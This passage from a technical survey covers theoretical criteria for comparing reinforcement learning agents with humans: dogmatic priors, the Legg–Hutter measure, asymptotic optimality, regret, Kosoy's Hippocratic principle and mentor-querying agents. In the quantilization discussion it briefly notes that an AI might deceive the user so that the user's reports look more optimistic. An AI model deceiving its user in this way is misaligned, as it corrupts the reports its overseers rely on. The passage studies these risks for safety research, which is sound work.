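If the agent's credence in the true environment is 0.9, its shortfall is at most 0.11. If the credence is 0.5 or less, the bound is at least 1 and doesn't rule out any possible shortfall. The credence need not rise over time, because the agent may avoid the actions that would distinguish the true environment from the false ones.

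Cohen and colleagues give an example in which an agent first explores, for good reason, and later gives up. The agent has two actions. Action 0 always pays 0.5. Action 1 pays 0 until some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on, or else it never pays at all. The agent gives credence 1/2 to "never" and credence

$$w(\nu_i)=\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$$

to the world $\nu_i$, in which action 1 starts to pay at step $i$. For $i=0$, this is 1/4. Future rewards lose a tenth of their weight with each step, so $\gamma=0.9$.

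An agent that always chooses action 0 has a value of 0.5. Suppose that it tries action 1 once, at step 0. With probability 1/4, it receives 1 and can continue with action 1, which gives a value of 1. Otherwise it gets nothing for one step and then 0.5 at every later step, for a value of $0.9\times0.5=0.45$. On average, trying first is worth

$$0.25\times1+0.75\times0.45=0.5875.$$

This is more than 0.5, so an agent that maximises its expected value has to explore early on.

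Now suppose that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and receives nothing. This rules out all worlds in which the action starts to pay by step 100. The later worlds began with a total credence of only 1/204, and after the update they have 1/103 between them. "Never" has the other 102/103. Even if action 1 were to pay immediately in all the remaining worlds, trying it again would be worth at most

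$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times1\approx0.455,$$

which is less than the 0.5 from action 0. Choosing action 0 produces no evidence about action 1, so the calculation comes out the same at every later step and the agent never tries again. Step 100 isn't special. A failure at step $t$ leaves a credence of $1/(t+3)$ that action 1 will ever pay, and trying again can only be worthwhile if this is above 1/11. The agent therefore gives up after its first failure at step 8 or later, if it hasn't done so already.

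If action 1 does start giving reward at step 150, a person who tries it again at step 200 receives 1 at every step from then on, while the agent continues to receive 0.5. The agent calculates that the person's policy at step 200 is worth at most 0.455, so it outperforms the person in its own expectation but actually receives half as much reward. Its estimate of its own future reward is exactly right throughout.

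Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to give up exploring when another attempt isn't worth the risk, because exploration can also destroy the agent. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he never tested it. Given the agent's beliefs, the person at step 200 was also taking a bad bet, unless they knew something about action 1 that the agent did not.

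### The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

An agent's beliefs may be absurd, so one option is to average over the same environments, with the same weights, for every agent. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter do this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure covers infinitely many environments, so it can't weight them all equally, because equal positive weights would have an infinite sum.

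Instead, each environment's weight depends on its simplicity. A universal Turing machine $U$ is a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program, and choosing one is like choosing a programming language. Let $K_U(\nu)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program for environment $\nu$ on this machine. In the notation that Leike and Hutter use for values, the intelligence of a policy is

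$$\Upsilon_U(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K_U(\nu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the empty history. An environment with a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. Leike and Hutter discount rewards as usual, whereas the original version avoids discounting by admitting only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1.

A human can have a score too. *Universal Intelligence* explicitly allows the agent to be a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. "More intelligent than a human" then means

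$$\Upsilon_U(\pi)>\Upsilon_U(\pi^h).$$

The human enters each environment without instructions and has to work out the goal from symbols and rewards. A high score in this test doesn't establish that the agent can do a person's job. If the shortest program that simulates a particular operating theatre is 1,000 bits long, that environment has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, so an agent could lose every patient in it and still score higher than the surgeon. A practical test also has to approximate the score, because the measure is only asymptotically computable, as Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

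*Universal Intelligence* justifies the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Intelligence tests reward this preference. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also produces the first four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. Someone might reject it because the sequence example supports preferring simple hypotheses when predicting, while the measure also gives more weight to success in simple environments, which is a separate claim.

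Hutter had already described the agent that scores highest on this measure. His AIXI, from 2000, maximises expected reward with such a universal prior as its beliefs. If AIXI and the measure use the same machine $U$, AIXI scores at least as high as any human, again because it attains the maximum.

### Bad universal priors

The measure would be objective if the choice of machine hardly mattered, as is the case in pure prediction. A predictor that uses a universal prior makes only a limited number of errors on a computable sequence of bits, and switching machines changes that limit by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that nothing comparable holds for agents, because an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, while a predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted.

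They demonstrate this with what they call a dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy $\pi$, for example "do nothing", and any universal mixture $\xi$. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first deviation, it pays 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. Then combine the two:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

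This is still a universal mixture, because every computable environment keeps a positive weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, both components predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged at 1 to $\varepsilon$. The agent therefore has credence $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ that deviating leads to hell, so the expected value of deviating is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is below $\varepsilon$. An agent that maximises expected value will follow $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so.

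With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent gives about 99% credence to the threat. If doing nothing gives a reward of 0.02 at every step, the agent will do nothing indefinitely, even if a person in its place would earn 0.9, because it expects the person's policy to be worth at most 0.0099. The agent never deviates, so it never gets the evidence that could refute the threat. Leike and Hutter also give an example in which an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than guessing at random.

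Their indifference prior, which applies to an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps, leads to an even emptier result. Before the agent's actions take effect, the machine that defines the prior scrambles them with all possible strings of bits, weighted equally. Under the resulting mixture, rewards don't depend on the agent's actions, so all policies have the same expected value. For anyone who holds this prior, every agent therefore matches every human in expectation.

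These constructions also make comparisons by intelligence arbitrary. Suppose the agent's first action is A and the human's is B. A new universal prior can put weight 0.99 on an environment that gives reward 0 forever after A and 1 forever after any other action, and weight 0.01 on the old universal prior. The human then scores at least 0.99 and the agent at most 0.01. Swapping A and B in the environment reverses the ranking. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI scores close to the minimum under some universal priors, and that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some universal prior. In his thesis, Leike concludes that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective.

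Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines behind their bad priors are unnatural choices, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". They report that Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another and found that this procedure doesn't settle on any distribution. Another idea is to admit only machines that can simulate a chosen reference machine, and that it can simulate, with short additional programs. But someone still has to choose the reference machine, and the restriction may not even exclude dogmatic priors. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, the dogmatic machine for $\varepsilon=0.01$ needs at most 7 extra bits to run the reference machine's programs. The length of the program that the reference machine needs to simulate the dogmatic one depends mainly on the descriptions of the reference machine and the policy, and "do nothing" is a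 very short policy.

The problem is smaller in some settings. An agent that looks only one step ahead still succeeds at predicting bits, because the prospect of losing later rewards doesn't affect its choices. Bayesian agents also do well across ergodic Markov decision processes, which contain no hell, provided their effective horizon grows without limit.

A more practical remedy is to make the agent explore more than its beliefs recommend. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* repeats this advice and names Thompson sampling as an example. In Thompson sampling, the agent regularly draws one world-model at random, with probabilities equal to its credences, and acts for a while as though that model were true. Leike proves that the value of such an agent approaches that of the best policy. In the example with two actions, suppose the agent tried action 1 at step 100, failed, and has not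 tried it since. At step 200, it has about a 0.5% chance of drawing a world in which action 1 already pays. It eventually tries the action again, and if the action started paying at step 150, the agent finds out.

When the agent explores in this way, the inequality no longer holds in its own expectation. By the agent's calculation, each new attempt is worth at most 0.455, while action 0 is worth 0.5. Leike and Hutter warn that another exploring agent, BayesExp, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Exploring to guard against a bad prior may therefore do serious harm when the agent's beliefs are already accurate.

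### What the human expects

A person deciding whether to hand over a job to an agent has their own beliefs, which may differ from the agent's and from any universal prior. An evaluator can take the expectation over the user's beliefs, the designer's (as Marklund and colleagues do), or a third party's. The person deciding can then at least tell whether the claim is true given their own beliefs. Two proposals from AI alignment research use such beliefs as the standard, but they compare the agent with different human policies.

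Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a criterion called instrumental efficiency. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, defines it relative to "you", the observer, and within a domain. An agent is instrumentally efficient if you can never think of a strategy within the domain that would achieve more utility, or more expected utility, than the agent's own strategy does. The agent's preferences, not yours, determine what counts as utility. The entry doesn't specify whose expectation it means. However, it defines efficiency in general as never making a real error that you can systematically predict in advance, which suggests yours. In symbols, with $U_A$ for the agent's utility and $\mathbb{E}_H$ for your expectation, the condition is

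$$\mathbb{E}_{H}[U_A(\pi)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{H}[U_A(\pi')]\quad\text{for every strategy }\pi'\text{ you can think of.}$$

This is more demanding than matching $\pi^h$, because people can often think of a better strategy than the one they would carry out. A driver who knows the fastest route but sometimes misses a turn can still name that route. AIXI with a dogmatic prior fails the test, since anyone who knows the threat is false can name a better strategy than doing nothing. An efficient agent can still be harmful, because the condition uses the agent's preferences. If the agent wants only paperclips, efficiency means you can't think of a way to make more paperclips than it will.

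Your expectation has to allow for what the agent knows and you don't. Suppose you think the underpass is equally likely to be clear or flooded. Your best plan is to take the bridge, which gives you a 0.6 chance of being on time. A robot with a reliable flood sensor has the same advantage as the dispatcher at the office window, so you expect it to be on time with probability 0.75, although you can't predict which route it will take. If you then see it enter the underpass, you should conclude that the underpass is clear. If you kept your old estimate of 0.55 for the underpass, you would think the robot should have taken the bridge. Arbital recommends the same inference in chess. When a strong program makes a move that surprises an ordinary player, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks or that the one they expected is worse.

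The inference depends on the observer being right to trust the robot. If the sensor is broken, an observer who treats the robot as efficient will explain away mistakes that should have warned them. A commenter on the entry makes a different objection, that neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes qualitatively when a system becomes better than people in every way. One reply is that we should expect efficiency from any system with enough cognitive power. If the commenter is right, someone choosing a criterion may not need one as strong as efficiency.

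Vanessa Kosoy's Hippocratic principle, proposed in 2021, is a weaker requirement. An AI shouldn't make things worse, in expectation under the user's beliefs, than they would be if the user handled them alone. The AI is compared with what the user would actually do, rather than with the best plan the user can think of. Kosoy motivates the principle with a choice between running an AI that satisfies it and continuing to think about other designs. Running the AI is at least as good by the user's own beliefs.

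Her formal version is

$$\forall T:\quad\mathbb{E}_{\upsilon\sim\zeta}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^u_\upsilon\mu_\upsilon}[V_\upsilon(T)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^a\mu_\upsilon}[V_\upsilon(T)]\big)_+\Big]\le\epsilon .$$

A universe $\upsilon$ fixes the environment $\mu_\upsilon$ and the user's policy $\pi^u_\upsilon$, and $\pi^a$ is the AI's policy. The event $T$ marks when the outcome is measured, and $V_\upsilon(T)$ is the value of the state at that time from the user's point of view. The subscript $+$ replaces negative numbers with 0, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number.

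Because of this subscript, a gain in one universe can't make up for a loss in another. In the example with worlds A and B, the agent falls short by 0.05 in A, and its gain in B counts as 0. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, the left-hand side is $0.9\times0.05=0.045$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the agent violates the principle even though it beats the human on average, by 0.505 to 0.5.

The formula also differs from the verbal principle. It averages over universes using the AI's prior $\zeta$, and the user's beliefs enter only through the values $V_\upsilon$. A bad prior can therefore make the condition meaningless. Suppose that the user's values agree with the rewards and that the AI has the dogmatic prior for "do nothing" with $\varepsilon=0.01$. This prior gives 99% of its weight to universes where anyone who acts ends up in hell, so doing nothing is no worse there than what the user would do.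 The remaining universes add at most 0.0099 to the expected shortfall. So the AI satisfies the formula for $\epsilon=0.01$ by doing nothing, even though a user who knows that the threat is false can see that doing nothing makes things worse.

An AI can always satisfy the condition by handing every decision back to the user, so Kosoy makes it a constraint on an AI that otherwise maximises the user's expected utility. To show that such an AI could improve on the user, she outlines a protocol in which the user keeps reporting how likely they are to succeed, and by when, if they continue alone. The AI considers what the user might do over a short period, ranks these possibilities by how optimistic the user's report would be at the end, and picks at random from the top fraction $\varphi$, a method called quantilization. A possibility may rank highly only because it makes the report wrong, for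 instance by deceiving the user. If the user's own behaviour would lead to this with probability $p$, the AI's choice does so with probability at most $p/\varphi$. For example, if $p$ is 1% and the AI picks from the top fifth, the limit is 5%.

The AI then repeats the procedure from the new situation. Kosoy keeps the periods short because users with a hard task may expect to fail eventually but seldom expect to fail soon, which keeps $p$ small. Short periods also reduce performance. In chess, she expects such an AI to play substantially better than its user but worse than a program that only tries to win.

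## Choosing how strong the guarantee should be

Once we have chosen a human reference and the beliefs to average over, we still have to decide how strong the guarantee should be. We can require the agent to reach the human's value from the first step or only eventually, for certain or with high probability, and in one environment or in every environment of a class. If the guarantee is too strong, the agent may have to take ruinous risks to meet it, and if it is too weak, an agent can meet it even after ruining everything.

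### The candidate criteria

The table lists six criteria. In each, $\mu$ can be any environment in a class $\mathcal{M}$, and $h_{<t}$ is the history that the agent itself has produced. The first two, from *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), compare the agent with the best possible policy.

| Criterion | Condition |
|---|---|
| Strong asymptotic optimality | $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\to 0$ with probability 1 |
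| Weak asymptotic optimality | $\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\big[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<k})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<k})\big]\to 0$ with probability 1 |
| Human-matching in the limit | $\liminf_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big]\ge 0$ with probability 1 |
| Sublinear regret against the human | $\limsup_{m\to\infty}R_m/m\le 0$ |
| High-probability guarantee with a margin | $V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\ge V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-\varepsilon$ for all $t\ge t_0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ |
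| At least as good in every environment | $V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<1})\ge V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}(h_{<1})$, where $h_{<1}$ is the empty history |

The regret after $m$ steps is the difference between two undiscounted totals:

$$R_m=\mathbb{E}^{\pi^h}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m}r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m}r_t\Big].$$

The human and the agent both start at step 1, so each faces the consequences of its own mistakes. Regret is sublinear if the average regret per step shrinks to zero or below. Regret can be negative because the agent may earn more than the human.

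An example from Leike shows how several of these criteria differ. One button always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0. The agent presses the zero-reward button at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good one otherwise. Suppose the human always presses the good button and $\gamma=0.9$. At each mistake, however late, the agent's value is at least 0.1 below the human's, so it fails strong asymptotic optimality and human-matching in the limit. But it makes only ten mistakes in the first 1,000 steps, so its regret over those steps is 10. Its regret is sublinear, and the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in this environment.

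Leike also studies asymptotic optimality in mean, which requires the expected shortfall to go to zero. Thompson sampling achieves this in every environment in a countable class, but it isn't strongly asymptotically optimal.

The high-probability guarantee is the most useful one for deciding when to trust an agent, if it gives a number for $t_0$. Without that number, it adds nothing to human-matching in the limit, which already means that some $t_0$ exists for every margin $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$. A related guarantee limits how many bad steps the agent takes, but not when the last one occurs. For finite Markov decision processes, Leike cites a bound proportional to $1/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3)$, up to logarithmic factors. This bound measures bad steps against the optimum. Halving the margin quadruples the number of bad steps allowed, and raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to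 0.99 multiplies it by 1,000. Leike notes that comparable rates are impossible in general environments.

If the class contains all computable environments, only an exact copy of the human is at least as good as the human in every environment, so the criterion leaves no room for improvement. Any agent that departs from the human's behaviour, as in the earlier example with the left and right turns, does worse than the human in some computable environment.

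In a small class, the agent may be able to do better than the person. Suppose again that the world is either clear or flooded, and that a courier tosses a coin before every trip to choose between the underpass and the bridge. The courier delivers 0.75 of the parcels on time in the clear world and 0.4 in the flooded one. A robot does the same until it has tried the underpass once. It then stays with the underpass if that parcel arrived on time and otherwise switches to the bridge for good. After that trial, it delivers an average of 0.87 of the parcels on time in the clear world and 0.52 in the flooded one, so it does better than the courier in both.

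### Which criteria imply which

| If the agent has | does it also have | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong asymptotic optimality | weak asymptotic optimality | Yes |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | human-matching in the limit | Yes, for any human |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | human-matching in the limit | No, but the shortfall vanishes on average over the steps |
| Human-matching in the limit | strong asymptotic optimality | Only if the human's value, from the agent's histories, approaches the optimum |
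| Strong asymptotic optimality | sublinear regret against the human | Yes if the environment is recoverable and the discount meets Leike's conditions; not in general |
| Human-matching in the limit | sublinear regret against the human | Yes if the human could recover from any history and the horizon grows, but more slowly than time; not in general |
| Sublinear regret against the human | human-matching in the limit | No |
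| Human-matching in the limit | a high-probability guarantee for every margin | Yes, and the reverse holds too, but $t_0$ may be unknown |
| At least as good in every environment | human-matching in the limit or sublinear regret | No |

Strong asymptotic optimality implies human-matching because no human can exceed the optimum from the same history. The last row fails because of discounting. With $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that earns 0.6 per step for 44 steps and nothing afterwards has a value of 0.594 at the start. This is higher than the value of 0.5 for a human who earns 0.5 per step forever, but after 1,000 steps the agent's regret is about 474.

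The condition in the fifth row is Leike's. He proves that asymptotic optimality in mean, and so also the strong version, leads to sublinear regret even against the best policy if the environment satisfies

$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\mu}\big[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big]\Big|\to 0.$$

Suppose one agent acts optimally until step $t$, another acts as badly as it can, and both act optimally from then on. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their values at step $t$ goes to zero as $t$ grows. Recoverability is the part of ergodicity that matters for regret, because it means good behaviour later can make up for earlier mistakes.

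Whether an environment is recoverable in this sense depends on the discount. Suppose a robot needs ten steps without reward to drive back to the depot and can then earn 1 per step. With $\gamma=0.9$, its value is 0.35 at the start of the drive, while a robot already at the depot has value 1. This gap is the same at step 1,000,000 as at step 10, so the condition fails even though the robot can always drive back. Leike therefore suggests a discount whose horizon grows, such as $\gamma_t=e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$. The 1% effective horizon is then about 940 steps at step 10,000 and 9,200 at step 1,000,000, so losing ten steps matters less and less. He also requires that the discount weights be positive and never increase, and that the horizon grow more slowly than $t$. If the horizon grew in proportion to $t$, the agent could lose a fixed fraction of everything earned so far in a single period of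 exploration.

### Why optimality can be too much to ask

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments if the discount is computable. In the first environment of their proof, the action "up" pays 0.5 and "down" pays 0. With $\gamma=0.9$, three consecutive steps carry 27% of the remaining weight, so an agent that kept choosing "down" three times in a row would keep falling well short of 0.5. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must therefore stop choosing "down" three times in a row after some step $T$. The second environment is identical except that a third consecutive "down" after step $T$ pays 1, as does every later "down". The agent never discovers this because it never tries the third "down". It continues to earn at most 0.5, while choosing "down" from then on would be worth 0.81.

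An agent that acts at random can escape this argument. Suppose it chooses "down" at step $t$ with probability $1/\ln t$, independently each time. The probability goes to zero, so the expected reward lost to exploring does too, but slowly enough that the agent still chooses "down" three times in a row again and again. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents a randomised agent, Inq, that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if its effective horizon is bounded. Inq explores more when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in.

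So the criterion can be met in principle, but the agent must never completely stop trying things, and some of them may be fatal. In their later paper on curiosity, Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem. It concerns events, which can be anything that an infinite history either contains or doesn't, such as the agent's destruction. An event $E$ is accessible infinitely often if four things exist:

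- a computable deterministic policy $\pi^E$,
- a recognisable type of situation that keeps recurring,
- a number of steps $k$,
- a probability $\varepsilon>0$ such that following $\pi^E$ for $k$ steps from any such situation causes $E$ with at least that probability.

Otherwise the event "becomes inaccessible". By the theorem, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments and the true environment satisfies the No Heaven Assumption, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1.

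The No Heaven Assumption is that the agent's value does not come arbitrarily close to 1 again and again,

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})<1\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

The assumption allows the agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not to receive near-maximal rewards for almost all of its effective horizon. The courier robot meets the assumption in both of its worlds because some parcels will always be late.

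### The Try Everything Lemma

The main step in the proof is a lemma that if a recognisable type of situation keeps recurring, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will try every computable course of action in it infinitely often, for any fixed number of steps.

Suppose the courier robot often passes a junction with an icy quay road but takes that road only five times. A second environment is identical to the real one until the sixth drive along the quay, then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, so the agent has to approach optimality there too. The agent never makes the sixth drive, so it gets the same observations and rewards in both environments and behaves the same way. By the No Heaven Assumption, its value stays below 1 by some fixed amount. But each time it passes the junction in the second environment, it could get a value of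 1 by turning onto the quay. Its shortfall there never disappears, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of drives.

Cohen and colleagues extend the one-step argument to manoeuvres of several steps by induction. If the agent performs the first $m-1$ steps of a manoeuvre infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step from completing all $m$. By the one-step argument, it must then take the last step infinitely often too.

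The theorem follows quickly. If each drive along the quay has at least a 1% chance of ending in the harbour, whatever happened before, the robot survives 100 drives with probability at most 0.37 and 1,000 drives with probability at most about 0.00004. The robot keeps returning as long as the road is open, so it ends up in the harbour with probability 1.

The result is slightly milder for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, because it holds only if the recurring situation makes up a positive fraction of all steps in the long run. If the robot passes the road ever more rarely, such an agent might never be destroyed.

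### What "destroyed or incapacitated" means

Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. The theorem covers every event, so readers can use their own definition. If destruction becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent that can act freely in the real world can normally destroy itself. They compare this to psychiatric hospitals, whose staff know that even a pen gives a patient that capacity. They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which is no less capable for being unable to destroy itself.

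This second half of the theorem is weaker than its name suggests. If the city closed the quay and every similarly dangerous place, destruction would become inaccessible, but the robot could still deliver parcels. Cohen and colleagues warn that, under a narrow definition of destruction, it could become inaccessible for obscure reasons that have little to do with incapacity. The theorem also puts no limit on how long the robot may work before the fatal drive. That could be a very long time, so a user who needs the robot for only ten years learns nothing from the theorem about the risk in those years.

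The result applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. The proof would not hold if the designers could exclude the environment where the sixth drive leads to permanent maximum reward. The No Heaven Assumption may also fail, for instance if people decide to give the agent near-maximal rewards forever and it recognises this. The agent could then stop exploring, but Cohen and colleagues regard this as basically freezing its policy. They add that the three best-known asymptotically optimal agents (Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq) try everything even where the assumption fails.

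In a forum post about *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen calls the paper's result "nothing too surprising" and recommends leaving exploration to a person or another trusted entity. Leike had already warned in 2016 that an asymptotically optimal agent must investigate every trap in case one hides a large reward.

The closest thing to a published reply comes from Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They agree that trying every behaviour is unsuitable when some errors are permanent, but they object that asymptotic optimality is too lenient, because an agent can make a catastrophic error and still satisfy the criterion by doing as well as possible afterwards. They make the same objection to earlier guarantees for agents with mentors, including those of Cohen and colleagues.

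### Why a limit can be too little

Suppose that a lever ends all reward permanently. The agent pulls it at step 1, while a human would have left it alone and earned 0.5 per step. From step 2 onwards, the agent and a human who takes over both have a value of 0, so the agent matches the human in the limit. It is even strongly asymptotically optimal, since the best policy from there also earns nothing. But its regret against the human grows by 0.5 per step and reaches about 500 after 1,000 steps. This example is derived from the definitions and is not a published experiment. Lattimore and Hutter describe the same problem for an agent that enters an inescapable "hell", and they consider it unavoidable for learning algorithms in non-ergodic environments.

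Partial damage also lowers the standard the agent has to meet. If an agent permanently halves all future rewards ten times, the human who takes over can earn only about 0.0005 per step instead of 0.5, and the agent then has to match only that amount.

Regret counts such losses, but it is harder to keep low. Leike describes two environments with two buttons each. In one, the left button leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right button to 0 forever. In the other, the buttons are swapped. Whichever button the agent presses, its regret against the best policy grows by 1 per step in one of the environments. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and conclude that a guarantee needs some further assumption, such as that errors are recoverable or that the agent has prior knowledge or outside help.

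Regret against a human can be sublinear in both environments, because the human also has to press a button before seeing any reward. If the human presses left with probability $p$ and the agent with probability $q$, the agent's regret after $m$ steps is $(p-q)m$ in one environment and $(q-p)m$ in the other. It is sublinear in both only if $q=p$. An agent can achieve this with a single query by letting the human press the first button. An agent that can neither ask nor look up what the human would do can match $p$ only by luck.

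An agent can have sublinear regret and still fail for a long time. Suppose it earns nothing for a million steps and then matches a human who earns 0.5 per step. Its regret reaches 500,000 and then stops growing, so its average loss per step still goes to zero. A useful claim therefore has to include an explicit bound on regret for a given number of steps.

Expected regret also averages over all runs. Suppose that 10% of robots wreck themselves at once and the rest earn 1 per step, while the human always earns 0.85. The robots average 0.9, so their expected regret is negative even though one in ten is wrecked. They would fail a high-probability guarantee that applies from the first step with $\delta=0.05$ and a small margin. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) discusses this problem in terms of non-ergodic reward processes, using a variation of Russian roulette as an example. In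 that paper, "ergodic" means that one agent's experience over a long time agrees with the average over many runs, not that every state can be reached from every other.

### Regret against a chosen reference policy

An explicit bound is possible against policies that can recover from the agent's mistakes. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, define regret relative to any reference policy $\pi'$ as

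$$\mathrm{Regret}_{\pi'}(T)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\lambda_{\pi'}-R_{t+1}\big)\Big],$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the agent's reward and $\lambda_{\pi'}$ is the long-run average reward of the reference policy in the same environment. The reference can be the optimal policy, but nothing in the definition prevents us from using a human.

Their bounds depend on how quickly the reference policy's average becomes visible. The reward averaging time $\tau$ is the smallest number for which

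$$\big|\lambda_{\pi'}(h,T)-\lambda_{\pi'}\big|\le\frac{\tau}{T}\quad\text{for every history }h\text{ and every }T,$$

where $\lambda_{\pi'}(h,T)$ is the expected average over $T$ steps if the policy takes over after $h$. Since $h$ can be any history, it includes those in which the agent has made serious mistakes. The reference policy has to recover from all of them at a total cost of at most $\tau$.

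Dong and colleagues illustrate their setting with a service station. Each customer pays $1 on arrival, and fast service costs $0.50 per step while slow service is free. Fewer customers come if any of the last dozen had to wait long. Always serving fast earns the best possible average, $0.50 per step. If this policy takes over from a slow agent, it needs only a dozen customers to repair the station's reputation, so its averaging time $\tau$ is finite. In the lever example, the averaging time is infinite because the human's average after the lever is 0 instead of 0.5, so $\tau$ would have to be at least $0.5T$ for every $T$.

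For their own learning agent, a version of an algorithm called Q-learning that starts with optimistic estimates, Dong and colleagues prove a bound against all policies with averaging time at most $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\lesssim\big(\sqrt{SA}+\tau\big)T^{4/5}+SA\,T^{1/5}+\tau^5+\overline{\Delta}_{\tau}T.$$

The agent sorts all histories into $S$ states and has $A$ actions. The distortion $\overline{\Delta}_\tau$ measures how much the best attainable value can differ between histories that the agent treats as the same state. The symbol $\lesssim$ omits constant and logarithmic factors. If a human's averaging time is at most $\tau$, the bound also applies to that human, even if we don't know the human's policy or the number of states in the environment.

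The agent may need a very long time to get there. With two states, two actions, $\tau=20$ and no distortion, the formula gives a bound of more than 1 per step after a million steps, which is no restriction because rewards are at most 1. After ten billion steps, the bound is about 0.22 per step. Halving that takes about 32 times as many steps. If the distortion isn't zero, its contribution per step never goes away.

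The averaging time $\tau$ also determines when matching the human in the limit controls regret. Dong and colleagues show that a policy's discounted value, normalised to lie between 0 and 1, differs from its long-run average by at most $(1-\gamma)\tau$, from any history. By Leike's method for turning values into regret, an agent that matches the human in the limit therefore loses at most $(1-\gamma)\tau$ per step in the long run. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\tau=5$, that is 0.05. If the horizon grows as Leike requires, the loss per step goes to zero.

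### Matching a human by copying or deferring

An agent can trivially satisfy all four criteria that mention a human by handing every decision to the human. Its policy is then $\pi^h$, so its value equals the human's after every history and in every environment, and its regret is zero. An agent that perfectly copied the human's policy would do equally well. Neither agent learns anything about the environment, and neither can earn more reward than the human.

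Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can trivially match its mentor by always deferring, but they want more because such an agent can't surpass the mentor and the mentor's time is valuable. A claim about a mentor-based agent therefore has to limit the number of queries as well as the shortfall in performance. For their agent Mentee, which the next section describes, they prove that the probability of querying the mentor goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues treat regret and the number of queries as separate objectives and require both to grow more slowly than the number of steps.

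These limits can still allow many queries. An agent that asks with probability $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$ makes about 2,000 queries in the first million steps, while one that asks with probability $1/\ln t$ makes about 79,000. Both probabilities go to zero, but one person might be able to supervise dozens of robots at the first rate and only one at the second.

A bound on the number of queries doesn't make up for a weak performance criterion. In the environment with the lever, an agent that pulls it at step 1 and never queries the human still matches the human in the limit. To exclude this agent, the claim has to compare rewards from the start or show that the agent avoids the lever.

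## Matching a human mentor while asking less and less

A courier robot that never takes the underpass can learn how well a driver who uses it would do by letting the driver handle some trips. But the driver's time is valuable, and a robot that stops asking too soon may never reach the driver's level. Michael Cohen and his co-authors designed two agents, BoMAI and Mentee, that decide when to ask a human mentor to take over by estimating how much they would learn. Both agents match their mentor's performance in the limit, and the probability that they ask for help goes to zero.

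### How BoMAI decides when to ask

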